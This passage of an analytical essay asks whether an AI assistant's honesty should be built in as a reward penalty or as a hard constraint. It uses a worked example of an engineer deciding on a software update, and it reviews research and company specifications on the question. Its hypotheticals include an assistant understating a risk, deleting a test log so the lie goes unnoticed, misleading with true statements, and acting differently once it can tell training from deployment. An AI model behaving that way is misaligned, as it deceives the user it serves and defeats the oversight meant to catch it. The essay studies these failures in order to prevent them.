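Procedural utility is less helpful when nobody discovers the lie. Frey and colleagues think that procedures matter because they give people information about themselves, such as that they are competent or respected by others. The deceived engineer still gets that impression, since she believes that she weighed the risk herself and that the assistant left the decision to her. A reward based on how well treated she feels would be at least as high for the lie as for the truth. For the reward to penalize the lie, theta has to include a preference about how the assistant actually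 treats her, whether or not she notices.

### What a lie would have to cost

Like the value of deciding from a true figure, a fixed penalty for deception would have to be larger than the lie's advantage over the truth. That advantage is 5 hours compared with saying only "10%", or a quarter of an hour if there is time to explain.

A flat charge treats a slight understatement like a gross one. The modeller could instead charge for the inaccuracy of the engineer's belief, using a *quadratic scoring rule*. Let $y$ be 1 if the update is faulty and 0 if it is sound, and let the charge be $w(b-y)^2$, where $w$ is a weight in hours. When the real risk is $x$, the average charge is

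$$w\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-y)^2\big] = w\,x(1-x) + w\,(b-x)^2.$$

The first term is the same whatever she believes, so only the second affects which report is best. The second is zero when her belief is exactly right, so if this penalty were the whole reward, the assistant would do best to give her whatever belief it considered accurate. The modeller doesn't need to know what the tests found, but does need to know $b$ and to find out whether the update was faulty, even when she stopped it.

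The false "5%" adds $w(0.05-0.10)^2 = 0.0025w$ to the average charge. To outweigh a gain of 5 hours, $w$ must exceed 2,000. The result is very different for other risks that the assistant might report as 5%:

| True risk | Hours gained by the lie | Flat charge that prevents it | Weight $w$ that prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 7 | above 7 | above 70,000 |
| 10% | 5 | above 5 | above 2,000 |
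| 15% | 2.5 | above 2.5 | above 250 |
| 19% | 0.5 | above 0.5 | above about 26 |

A flat penalty of 7.5 hours prevents all of these lies, but no value of $w$ does, because as the true risk approaches 5%, the error shrinks to zero while the gain from lying approaches 7.5 hours. Reporting 6% as 5% reverses the engineer's decision just as completely as a bigger lie would, even if, as the defender might reply, it hardly misinforms anyone. If she objects to someone else making her choice, the size of the error is a poor measure of her loss.

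The charge must also grow with the stakes. For an update 100 times as important, success saves 1,000 hours and failure loses 4,000. The engineer's rule and the 20% break-even point stay the same, but the lie about a 10% risk now gains 500 hours, so the flat charge must exceed 500 and $w$ must exceed 200,000. An assistant with a fixed charge of 8 hours would be honest about every routine update but lie about the important ones.

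The defender can reasonably say that the engineer minds more about being misled on important matters, so the penalty for deceiving her should rise with the stakes. How fast it should rise depends on her preferences. If the penalty were only the small share of expected earnings that people gave up for control in the quiz experiment, it would always be too small to prevent a lie when there was no time to explain. A penalty that always exceeded the gain from lying would prevent the lie, but it would then act as a constraint.

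### Learning that she minds

In an assistance game, the assistant has to infer theta from what the human does. This makes $d$ very hard to infer, because an engineer who never discovers the lie behaves the same way whether or not she minds being lied to.

Suppose the assistant considers it equally likely that $d$ is 0 or 8 hours. On average, the lie about a 10% risk is worth $5 - 4 = 1$ hour and the bare truth is worth 0, so the assistant lies. The engineer reads "5%" and approves the update, as she would for either value of $d$. By Bayes' rule,

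$$P(d=8 \mid \text{approves}) = \frac{1\cdot 0.5}{1\cdot 0.5 + 1\cdot 0.5} = 0.5.$$

After a thousand approvals, the probability is still one half. If $d$ is really 8, each of those lies left her 3 hours worse off by her own standards, and she could not have shown the assistant this by anything she did. In the paperclip game, the human gave up a little reward to show the robot what she wanted. She could do that only because she knew the robot needed to learn it.

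Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, reach a similar conclusion about how much a policymaker should tell an ill-informed citizen whose beliefs affect her well-being. They show that we can't answer this question using a utility function based, as is usual, on revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they choose.

If the assistant could learn $d$ by asking, without changing anything else, it would lie only to an engineer who didn't mind, and the average would rise from 1 hour to 2.5. But asking "Would you mind if I understated a risk?" might make the engineer doubt every later "5%" and stop those updates. The average would then fall to 0, so the assistant would do better not to ask.

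Instead, the developer could ask the engineer to choose between two disclosed policies when she installs the assistant. One always shows the tests' figure. The other may write "5%" when the risk is 10% and, by the earlier calculation, saves an average of 2.5 hours more per update if she follows its advice. If she understands this and still chooses the first, she values true figures at at least 2.5 hours per update.

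This is a good answer, but it measures something slightly different, because an engineer who accepts the second policy has knowingly delegated the decision. She might object much more strongly to an assistant that did the same thing secretly.

The defender could also base the assistant's starting probabilities on what other people have said after finding out that someone lied to them. The assistant would then treat the engineer as a typical person. It would still learn nothing about her in particular, and people vary a great deal in how much they mind being lied to.

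### Charging for deception that nobody notices

Even if the modeller knows $d$, somebody has to decide when to apply the penalty. The easiest time is when someone discovers the deception, but that gives the assistant a reason to hide it.

Suppose the charge for discovered deception is 20 hours and people discover half of all lies. The false "5%" then costs 10 hours on average and gains 5, so the assistant tells the truth. Now let it spend an hour's worth of effort on deleting the test log, which reduces the chance of discovery to one in ten. Lying and deleting the log is worth

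$$5 - 1 - 0.1\cdot 20 = 2$$

hours, which is better than telling the truth. We have assumed that nobody ever discovers the lie, and in that case no charge for discovered deception makes any difference.

The reward should therefore penalize the deception itself, which is hard to measure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four things that definitions of manipulation draw on: whether the system has an incentive to influence someone, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Tests for intent often require access to the system's goals and its model of the world, which may be impossible to determine. Researchers could test for covertness by asking people whether they noticed the influence, but people may misunderstand how the system works, and the question itself may lead them to say yes.

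The defender has a better method for the update example. During training, the developer can use simulated updates with known test results and penalize the assistant for every false figure, whether or not anyone discovers it. To check for statements that are true but misleading, the developer can ask real engineers how risky they thought each update was. Their answers can show that they believed the risk was 5% when the tests showed 10%, even if nobody noticed any deception. But an assistant that performs well in training could still behave differently at work if it can tell training from real work.

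Carroll and colleagues also discuss penalising influence heavily as a remedy. This would discourage the assistant from telling the lie, but also from teaching the engineer that she should accept any risk below 20%. They point out that people change in many ways that are good for them, such as by learning something from the news. The modeller needs to separate the influence the engineer would welcome from the rest, which requires knowing what the engineer wants.

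### What a price permits

Suppose the modeller has solved these problems and knows that the engineer values a true report at exactly 6 hours. The assistant will no longer tell a lie that gains her 5 hours, but it will tell one that gains her 8, because she still comes out 2 hours ahead. If she has a right not to be deceived, this is the wrong result.

Suppose you would sell your car for $6,000, and a stranger who badly needs it takes it from your drive and leaves $8,000 in an envelope. He has paid more than your price, but he still took your car without asking. The assistant has even less of an excuse, because it gives the engineer nothing in return. The penalty is subtracted from a reward they share, so it only records her loss.

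The defender can reply that the penalty for lying reflects the human's own preferences. People trade honesty for other things, and if she would sincerely accept a helpful lie in exchange for 8 hours, it seems fussy to insist that she has been wronged. If she minds the assistant making the trade without asking, theta can include a separate penalty for that.

The first part of this reply is somewhat persuasive for small matters. The second part doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough gain can outweigh the new penalty too. An engineer who thinks that no gain would entitle the assistant to lie to her can't express this in theta unless the gains have an upper limit.

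### Rewarding her power instead

The modeller may not need to know what the engineer minds. An assistant could aim to preserve her power, meaning her ability to get whatever she might want. It would then avoid deceiving her if deception reduced that power, but whether deception does so depends on how one measures power.

*Empowerment*, a measure from information theory, is the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens next. The original form assumes that she acts in whatever way would carry the most information. The engineer's button determines whether the update is installed, so her empowerment is 1 bit, or one yes-or-no choice, whatever the assistant reports. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses *effective* empowerment, which is based on how she actually behaves. With a 10% risk, she always stops the update after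 a true report and always runs it after the lie. Her action carries no information in either case, so both score 0 bits, and effective empowerment, like the original form, doesn't penalize the lie.

Yang and colleagues also found that increasing one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's. In simulated grid worlds, they trained an assistant to empower a user by moving boxes while a bystander pursued his own goals. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27–96% of the layouts. The engineer's customers are in the same position as the bystander.

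Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by the range of goals a person can reach. Let $V(g)$ be the probability that she would achieve goal $g$ if she had it, given how she really behaves, mistakes included. With their preferred settings, her power in bits is

$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^2.$$

Suppose the engineer has two possible goals, to install the update or to keep the old version, and her habit makes her stop any update above 5% whichever goal she has. After a true report of "10%", she can only keep the old version, so her power is $\log_2(0+1) = 0$. After the false report of "5%", she can achieve either goal and her power is $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit, so the lie increases her power by this measure.

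The follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham 2026), derives a similar measure from axioms. Under one of them, Consequentialism, a person's ability to reach a goal depends only on the probabilities of different courses of events. Her beliefs therefore matter only through what she does, as in a common-payoff model. Goals that take longer to reach also count for less in the newer measure, so a slow explanation would score slightly below the lie.

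Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another when this helps those people achieve their goals. For example, two colleagues might each be willing to check the other's code, but only if the other has already started. The robot could tell each of them that the other has started. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's power overall. They suggest that a penalty for the gap between what people believe others do and what others actually do could discourage it. This penalty too would depend on people's beliefs, and the modeller would again have to choose its weight.

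Two features of their approach help with earlier difficulties. In the 2025 version, the robot assumes that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out, so it gains by making binding commitments. An engineer that cautious would ignore "5%" from an assistant that hadn't committed to any way of reporting. But the real engineer already trusts the figure, so her assistant has less to gain from a commitment. The 2025 objective also limits how far gains can offset losses. With the recommended settings, no increase in one person's power can make up for taking away another person's last yes-or-no choice, provided the first already had at least one such choice. A reward can therefore be a real number and still make some losses impossible to offset, because the gains are bounded. This doesn't protect the engineer, because she loses nothing by this measure when the assistant lies to her.

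Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines a person's power as what she can guarantee herself whatever an adviser says. Suppose an update has a 30% risk, so that running it loses 5 hours on average. On her own, the engineer could stop the update and lose nothing. If she follows the assistant's advice half of the time, she would lose 2.5 hours on average under the worst possible advice, so the most she can guarantee herself is −2.5 hours. This guarantee falls as she relies more on advice.

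This quantifies Pettit's idea of domination, as Oberman intends. But the measure depends on how much the engineer relies on the assistant, not on whether it lies. An honest assistant that she always obeys reduces her guarantee as much as a deceptive one. Oberman's overall index of disempowerment also subtracts a credit for a benevolent adviser, so the benefit of a helpful lie can offset the loss. And the model covers only people who either follow advice or ignore it, whereas the engineer uses the assistant's figure to reach her own decision.

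*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, counts an inaccurate belief about reality as disempowering in itself. By that standard, the false "5%" disempowers the engineer even if everything goes well. The study also counts actions that don't fit a person's values, so the truth without an explanation is disempowering too, because it leads her to stop an update that she would run if she thought it through. Explaining the truth avoids both problems. When there is no time to explain, a modeller using this measure as a reward would still have to decide how many hours an accurate belief is worth.

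## Imposing honesty as a constraint

A modeller who makes honesty a constraint doesn't have to decide how much reward an accurate belief is worth. The constraint limits which policies the assistant may follow, and the assistant maximizes reward only among those that remain. If the constraint rules out false reports, the assistant may not make one, however many hours it would save.

### A limit on one's own actions

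The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits *side constraints*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates them with a case in which A can stop W from killing three people only by killing B, who has provoked nobody. If A's goal were to minimize the number of killings, A should kill B. Under a side constraint, A may not, because the constraint applies to A's own actions and sets no target for the total number of killings.

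A side constraint forbids an assistant to lie even when the lie would prevent other lies. Suppose a second, badly made assistant is about to give the engineer three false reports. If her own assistant falsely told her that the second one was leaking her passwords, she would uninstall it at once. An assistant that loses a fixed number of hours for every false report she receives would tell that lie, because it would lose fewer hours for one false report than for three. The constraint also forbids the assistant to lie today so that it will lie less often next month.

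Nozick's main argument for side constraints is that people lead separate lives. Someone may sensibly accept a hardship now for a greater benefit later, but when one person suffers for the good of others, nothing compensates that person. This is a good argument against sacrificing people, but it doesn't apply to the engineer, because she herself gains from the lie. Nozick conceded that an argument against sacrificing one person for another doesn't by itself rule out paternalism.

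The encyclopedia describes two ways to protect a right. Under a *liability rule*, others may override the right if they leave its holder no worse off. Under a *property rule*, they need her consent. A liability rule would allow the false "5%" because it leaves the engineer 5 hours better off, so a constraint that forbids it has to work like a property rule. Justifying a property rule requires a reason to respect her choice even when she chooses badly. Nozick's book uses both rules in different chapters but mostly doesn't offer such a reason, while Korsgaard and Shiffrin do.

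*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), a critical chapter on Nozick, argues that he moves without justification from "to some extent" to "entirely". The same mistake is easy to make here. A lie takes away some of the engineer's autonomy, but it doesn't follow that no benefit could ever justify the lie.

### Constraints in a decision problem

The simplest formal version deletes false reports from the assistant's list of actions, as the model of consent did whenever the engineer had given no permission. A more flexible version is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the assistant maximises one quantity while keeping another below a limit:

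$$\max_{\pi^A} J(\pi^H, \pi^A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\right] \le k.$$

Here $C_t$ is 1 if the report in round $t$ is false and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is a budget. Honesty is a side constraint only if $k = 0$. Suppose half of all updates have a 6% risk, where a lie gains 7 hours, and half have a 15% risk, where it gains 2.5. With a budget of one lie per ten updates, the assistant does best to tell the engineer all its lies in the 6% updates, where each lie gains more. This adds an average of 0.7 hours per update.

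A *strict priority ordering*, also called a lexicographic ordering, ranks policies first by how often they involve lying and uses the hours only to break ties. Unlike a constraint, it still identifies a best policy when every available one involves some lying.

A single reward can't always replace a constraint. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. For some sets of acceptable policies, no such reward makes exactly those policies earn the most. Suppose the engineer lets the assistant write every risk as a percentage or every risk as failures per thousand, but not mix the two. If both consistent policies earn the most possible, then both formats are best actions in every state, so a policy that mixes them also earns the most.

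A plain ban on false figures avoids this problem. If the reward consists only of a fixed penalty for false reports, the policies that maximize it are exactly the honest ones. The problem returns when an engineer considers how the assistant reports in other cases.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, set a stricter requirement, that the reward reproduce a whole ranking of policies, including the poor ones. They found that a single reward can't do this for strict priority orderings except in special cases. Suppose one assistant never reports anything, so the engineer stops every update and gains nothing. Another gains the engineer an average of 3.75 hours per update and reports honestly except for one lie in a million reports. A strict ordering that puts honesty first ranks the silent assistant higher.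 But if the reward subtracts a penalty of 164 hours per lie, this lowers the second assistant's average by only 0.000164 hours, so the second assistant scores higher. A large enough penalty would reverse this, but the second assistant would again score higher if its lies were rare enough.

The reward and the strict ordering can still rank the same policy best, which is all that matters for an assistant that optimises perfectly. They rank imperfect assistants differently, and there the reward's ranking seems more sensible. Skalse and Abate also show that a single reward cannot express most *modal* tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. Pettit's demand that the assistant be unable to interfere is modal in this sense.

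### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi, whose proof that corrigibility and benefit are independent came up earlier, also designed an assistant that puts truthfulness ahead of its task. In a one-round game, the assistant sends a message and then acts at once, waits for the human's approval or switches itself off. It maximises

$$U_A = \alpha_1U_1 + \alpha_2U_2 + \alpha_3U_3 + \alpha_4U_4 + \alpha_5U_5,$$

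where the weights get smaller from left to right. Suppose that reporting and waiting for approval affects neither the off switch nor any other goal the modeller wants to keep open. With one choice of weights, the two reports on an update with a 10% risk score as follows:

| Objective | How the assistant scores | Weight | True "10%" | False "5%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching off | 163 | +1 | +1 |
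| $U_2$, access to the switch | minus any change in the expected chance that the off switch works | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 82 | +1 | −1 |
| $U_4$, caution | minus the average change in how well a list of other goals could be met | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| $U_5$, the task | hours gained | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **245** | **86** |

The lie loses 164 points on truthfulness and gains 5 on the task. To make sure that no lie ever pays, the weights have to meet three conditions:

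$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\alpha_5.$$

$B$ is the size of the largest payoff, positive or negative, the task can produce. For a routine update it is 40, the hours lost in a failure. The constant $c_{\min}$, between −1 and 0, sets the size of the caution penalty, and here it is −1. The right-hand sides then come to 162.5, 80.5 and 80, so the weights in the table just meet the conditions.

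The second condition is easier to read when doubled. A lie loses $2\alpha_3 = 164$. It can gain at most 161, which is $\alpha_4 = 81$ from a better caution score plus $2B\alpha_5 = 80$ from moving the task from its worst payoff to its best.

This utility is an ordinary weighted sum, though Nayebi calls it lexicographic. It ranks honesty above the task only because the task's payoffs are bounded, which lets a large enough penalty work as a constraint. If the update is 100 times as important, the same lie gains 500 hours and the assistant tells it. Nayebi proposes scaling or clipping the payoffs. Scaling works if the modeller knows the largest possible stakes in advance. Clipping at 40 hours also keeps the assistant honest, but the assistant then treats a loss of 4,000 hours the same as a loss of 40.

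The weights also leave little room for error. Nayebi proves that if the assistant learns its objectives imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the probability that it lies, acts without approval or takes an irreversible step is at most $C\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the planning shortfall plus four times the largest error in the learned utility. For these weights $C$ is 7/3, so guaranteeing a probability below 1% requires an $\varepsilon$ below about 0.004 hours, or 15 seconds of work. Larger weights give wider margins but magnify any mistake in scoring the truth.

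A second theorem covers many rounds, but its conditions are harder to meet than they look. One requires a margin smaller than $\alpha_4$ to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B\alpha_5$. Since $\alpha_4$ is the smallest of those four weights, $B_{\max}$ is more than four times $\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, which means each round matters less than a ninth as much as the one before. The one-round result doesn't need this condition and is enough for the engineer's case.

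### True statements that mislead

Nayebi's test of truth assigns each message $m$ a set $[\![m]\!]$ of situations in which it is true. A situation pairs the state of the world with what the assistant has observed. A message passes if the actual situation belongs to its set. The message "The tests put the risk at 5%" fails because the assistant observed 10%.

"The last forty updates of this kind caused no trouble" passes the test if it is true. If the engineer infers that the risk is low and approves, the assistant scores 163 + 82 + 5 = 250, compared with 245 for the plain figure and 249.75 for a quarter-hour explanation. The ranked assistant therefore misleads her with a true statement, for the same reason that the lie scored higher under the shared reward. Silence also passes, because the test covers only messages the assistant sends, and it also scores 250 if she approves anything the assistant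 doesn't flag.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) defends judging AI systems by what they say rather than by its effects. A standard that required proof of harm would be hard to apply and would miss people who don't realise they have been deceived, such as the engineer. The paper also favours *truthfulness*, saying only what is true, over *honesty*, saying only what one believes, because an honest system with a strong incentive to say something false also has an incentive to believe it first. For example, the engineer's assistant could run a weak test that finds a 5% risk and then sincerely report that figure.

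No system can always be right, so Evans and colleagues propose banning *negligent falsehoods*, statements that a contemporary AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. This ban would cover the false "5%" and probably the convenient test. It would not cover the forty quiet updates, because the statement about them is true. To cover those too, the rule would have to apply to the belief the assistant tries to produce, which again raises the difficulty of finding out what she believes.

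### A rule that can leave her worse off

The best-known formal objection to such rules comes from welfare economics. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001) proves that any standard that gives weight to something besides people's utilities will sometimes rank an outcome above one that everybody prefers. The proof assumes that the standard is continuous in some good, so that a tiny increase in that good can't make the score jump.

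To sketch the proof, let $u$ be the engineer's utility and $W$ the standard's score. If $W$ depends on something besides $u$, there are two outcomes $x$ and $y$ that are equally good for her, but $W(x) > W(y)$. If we add a small enough amount of some good she values to $y$, she prefers $y$, but $x$ still scores higher on $W$.

Suppose the engineer doesn't mind being lied to, but the modeller subtracts 6 hours from the score of every lie. An honest report and a lie that each save her 5 hours are equally good for her, but the modeller scores them 5 and −1. If the lie saves her 6 hours instead, it is better for her but scores only 0. The modeller still picks the honest report, which saves her an hour less than the lie would have.

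Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) replied that the theorem proves less than its title suggests. It shows that decisions *within* a society must depend only on its members' utilities. Social choice theorists usually use "welfarism" to mean something stronger, that the same rule for combining utilities applies whatever people's preferences are. In their 2004 answer, published under the same title, Kaplow and Shavell agreed but called the point irrelevant, because popular ideas of fairness violate even the weaker requirement.

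With one human, the dispute disappears because there are no utilities to combine. A standard that never goes against her preferences must rank outcomes exactly as she does, whatever those preferences are. The theorem then implies that any continuous standard that gives honesty more weight than she does will sometimes leave her worse off by her own preferences. Defenders of a right not to be deceived never claimed otherwise, since a rule that protects her choice whether or not she chooses well must sometimes have this result.

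The theorem depends on continuity. Without it, a modeller could maximise the engineer's utility and prefer honesty only to break exact ties. This ordering gives honesty some weight of its own and never goes against her preferences. However, it is too weak to be much use. It ranks an instant explanation above the lie, but not one that takes a minute of her time.

Two further points weaken the objection. If the engineer minds deception, her utility already reflects that, so an honest report and a lie that save equal hours aren't equally good for her. If she prefers the helpful lie, she can waive the rule, so the rule leaves her worse off only when she would have waived it but hasn't, perhaps because nobody asked. When someone can give or refuse permission, it seems reasonable to accept that loss rather than let the assistant guess.

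### Uncertainty and emergencies

Absolute rules also have trouble with risk. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop him is to shoot him. Suppose shooting him is permissible if he means to kill them but absolutely wrong if he is innocent, and nobody can be sure which is true.

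If the rule forbids shooting a skier whenever there is any chance that he is innocent, it forbids far too much, since there is nearly always some chance. If it forbids shooting only when that chance is above a threshold, it can contradict itself when there are two skiers. The chance that each is innocent may be just below the threshold while the chance that at least one is innocent is above it, so the rule permits shooting each skier but forbids shooting both.

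A rule that the assistant can say only what is true faces the same problem. Suppose the assistant must be at least 95% sure of anything it says, and it is 99% sure of each of six independent statements. It can make each statement separately, but it can't send a report containing all six, because the chance that they are all true is $0.99^6$, or about 94%.

Nayebi's design avoids this contradiction by weighing the risk, but the assistant would often do better to say nothing. A false message loses 164 points even if the mistake is innocent, so a statement the assistant is 99% sure of loses 1.64 points on average, and one it is 90% sure of loses 16.4. The modeller can fix most of this problem by having the assistant report its evidence, since a statement like "The tests put the risk at 10%" is true even if the tests are wrong.

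A rule against *lying* is easier to keep than a rule against misleading, because it concerns what the speaker believes. An assistant that says something false because its tests gave wrong results hasn't lied. But it can't be sure what an engineer will infer from a true statement, so a rule against misleading her needs a threshold for how much risk of doing so is acceptable, and Jackson and Smith's objection applies to that threshold.

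The rule is harder to defend in an emergency. Suppose the update would prevent a hospital's ventilators from failing tonight. It has a 10% risk, the engineer will stop it if she knows about the risk, and there is no time to argue. An absolute rule against deceiving her would require the assistant to let the ventilators fail. Nozick left open whether rights hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

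Many philosophers therefore accept a constraint against deception that gives way when enough is at stake. Mathematically, this is a very large but finite penalty. In the reward, the size of the penalty reflects what the engineer would accept in exchange for being misled, whereas in the hospital case it reflects how much must be at stake before the patients' claims override hers. That threshold doesn't depend on how much she minds being misled.

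The example also needs contrived assumptions to make lying the only option. "Patients may die tonight unless you approve this" is true and takes a few seconds to read. Most engineers would approve, and one who refused would at least know that patients might die.

### What the companies have written

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published rules for its models' behaviour, includes a short list of *hard constraints*, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Like Nozick's side constraints, these limit what the model itself does and do not give it the goal of preventing such things elsewhere. Anthropic accepts that the constraints will give bad results in some rare cases, for the sake of predictability. The document also partly answers Jackson and Smith, since the hard constraints are meant for cases where the model knows, or thinks it quite likely, that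 an action is of a forbidden kind.

Honesty isn't on the list, though Anthropic wants it to work as "something quite similar". The model should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and it shouldn't tell even white lies, such as praising an unwelcome gift. This standard would forbid telling the engineer that a 4% risk is 1% to spare her a worried weekend.

The constitution gives several reasons for a model to be honest. Honesty is central to human ethics, and people will need to trust AI systems as those systems become more capable and influential. A model also talks to so many people that a lie which looks right in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. Most of these reasons depend on scale or on the lie being discovered, so they are much weaker for a single lie that nobody ever finds out about. Anthropic also mentions respect for people's agency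 and their ability to reason for themselves, which is just as strong a reason against a lie that stays hidden.

Anthropic defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that someone hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if she understood what was happening. A separate requirement, that the model sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, rules out the false "5%" even if someone argues that it isn't deception because the engineer would agree to the lie once she understood her mistake.

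OpenAI (2025) treats honesty as a default in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The assistant shouldn't mislead anyone by saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The Spec also rules out white lies. In one example, the assistant may not assure a user who cheated on his girlfriend that she will forgive him. But explicit instructions from a developer or user can override this default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults, which includes honesty.

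The Model Spec strictly ranks responses from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing confidential information. Honesty therefore ranks below confidentiality when the two conflict, although OpenAI limits this to information that is explicitly marked confidential or protected by higher-level rules. OpenAI's main reason for honesty is trust, but it also wants users to keep "informed control" over what the assistant does, which the deceived engineer lacks.

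The two documents would treat her case differently in some respects:

| What the assistant does | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| reports "5%" for a 10% risk | forbids it | forbids it by default |
| mentions only the forty quiet updates, to mislead her | forbids it | forbids it by default |
| deliberately leaves out the risk | sets only a weak duty to volunteer information | counts it as a lie if the risk is material |
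| understates risks because her employer told it to | forbids it if this could deceive her | lets the instruction override the rule, though the employer may break OpenAI's usage policies |
| understates risks because she asked it to | allows it | allows it |

OpenAI is stricter about withholding information, while Anthropic is stricter about letting instructions override honesty. The second difference probably matters more for the engineer, because under the Model Spec her employer could waive her claim to the truth without telling her, which leaves her with little protection.

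According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft's draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and models should fail a task before working around the rules. The 37-page document is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), and Microsoft has asked for comments on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). If the engineer's 5% limit counts as a rule, a model following the draft should let her stop the update. But the firm rule in that ranking is about control, so the false "5%" breaks it only if misleading the engineer about a risk counts as working around her. A definition of control like Carey and Everitt's, which a helpful lie can satisfy, would allow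 the false figure.

### From a written rule to behaviour

A modeller can delete false reports from a list of actions, but a company has to train an AI model to avoid them, and the model may learn something narrower than the rule. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the whole Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, and honesty was among the areas that improved. That is real progress, but a constraint has to hold in every case, and these results show compliance only in most test cases.

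High scores on familiar cases may also be weak evidence of how a model will behave in new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them on fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training on cases much like the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although those situations were very different from the test's. Documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

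This suggests that examples of honest risk reports might teach an assistant to be honest in risk reports and little else, and that teaching it the reasons for honesty may work better.

The engineer's case is hard for any such training. A model trained not to flatter people about their gifts or their relationships has learned to resist lies that please, but the false "5%" looks more like doing the job well. It gets a sound update installed and satisfies the engineer, and any further training that rewards finished tasks will favour it.
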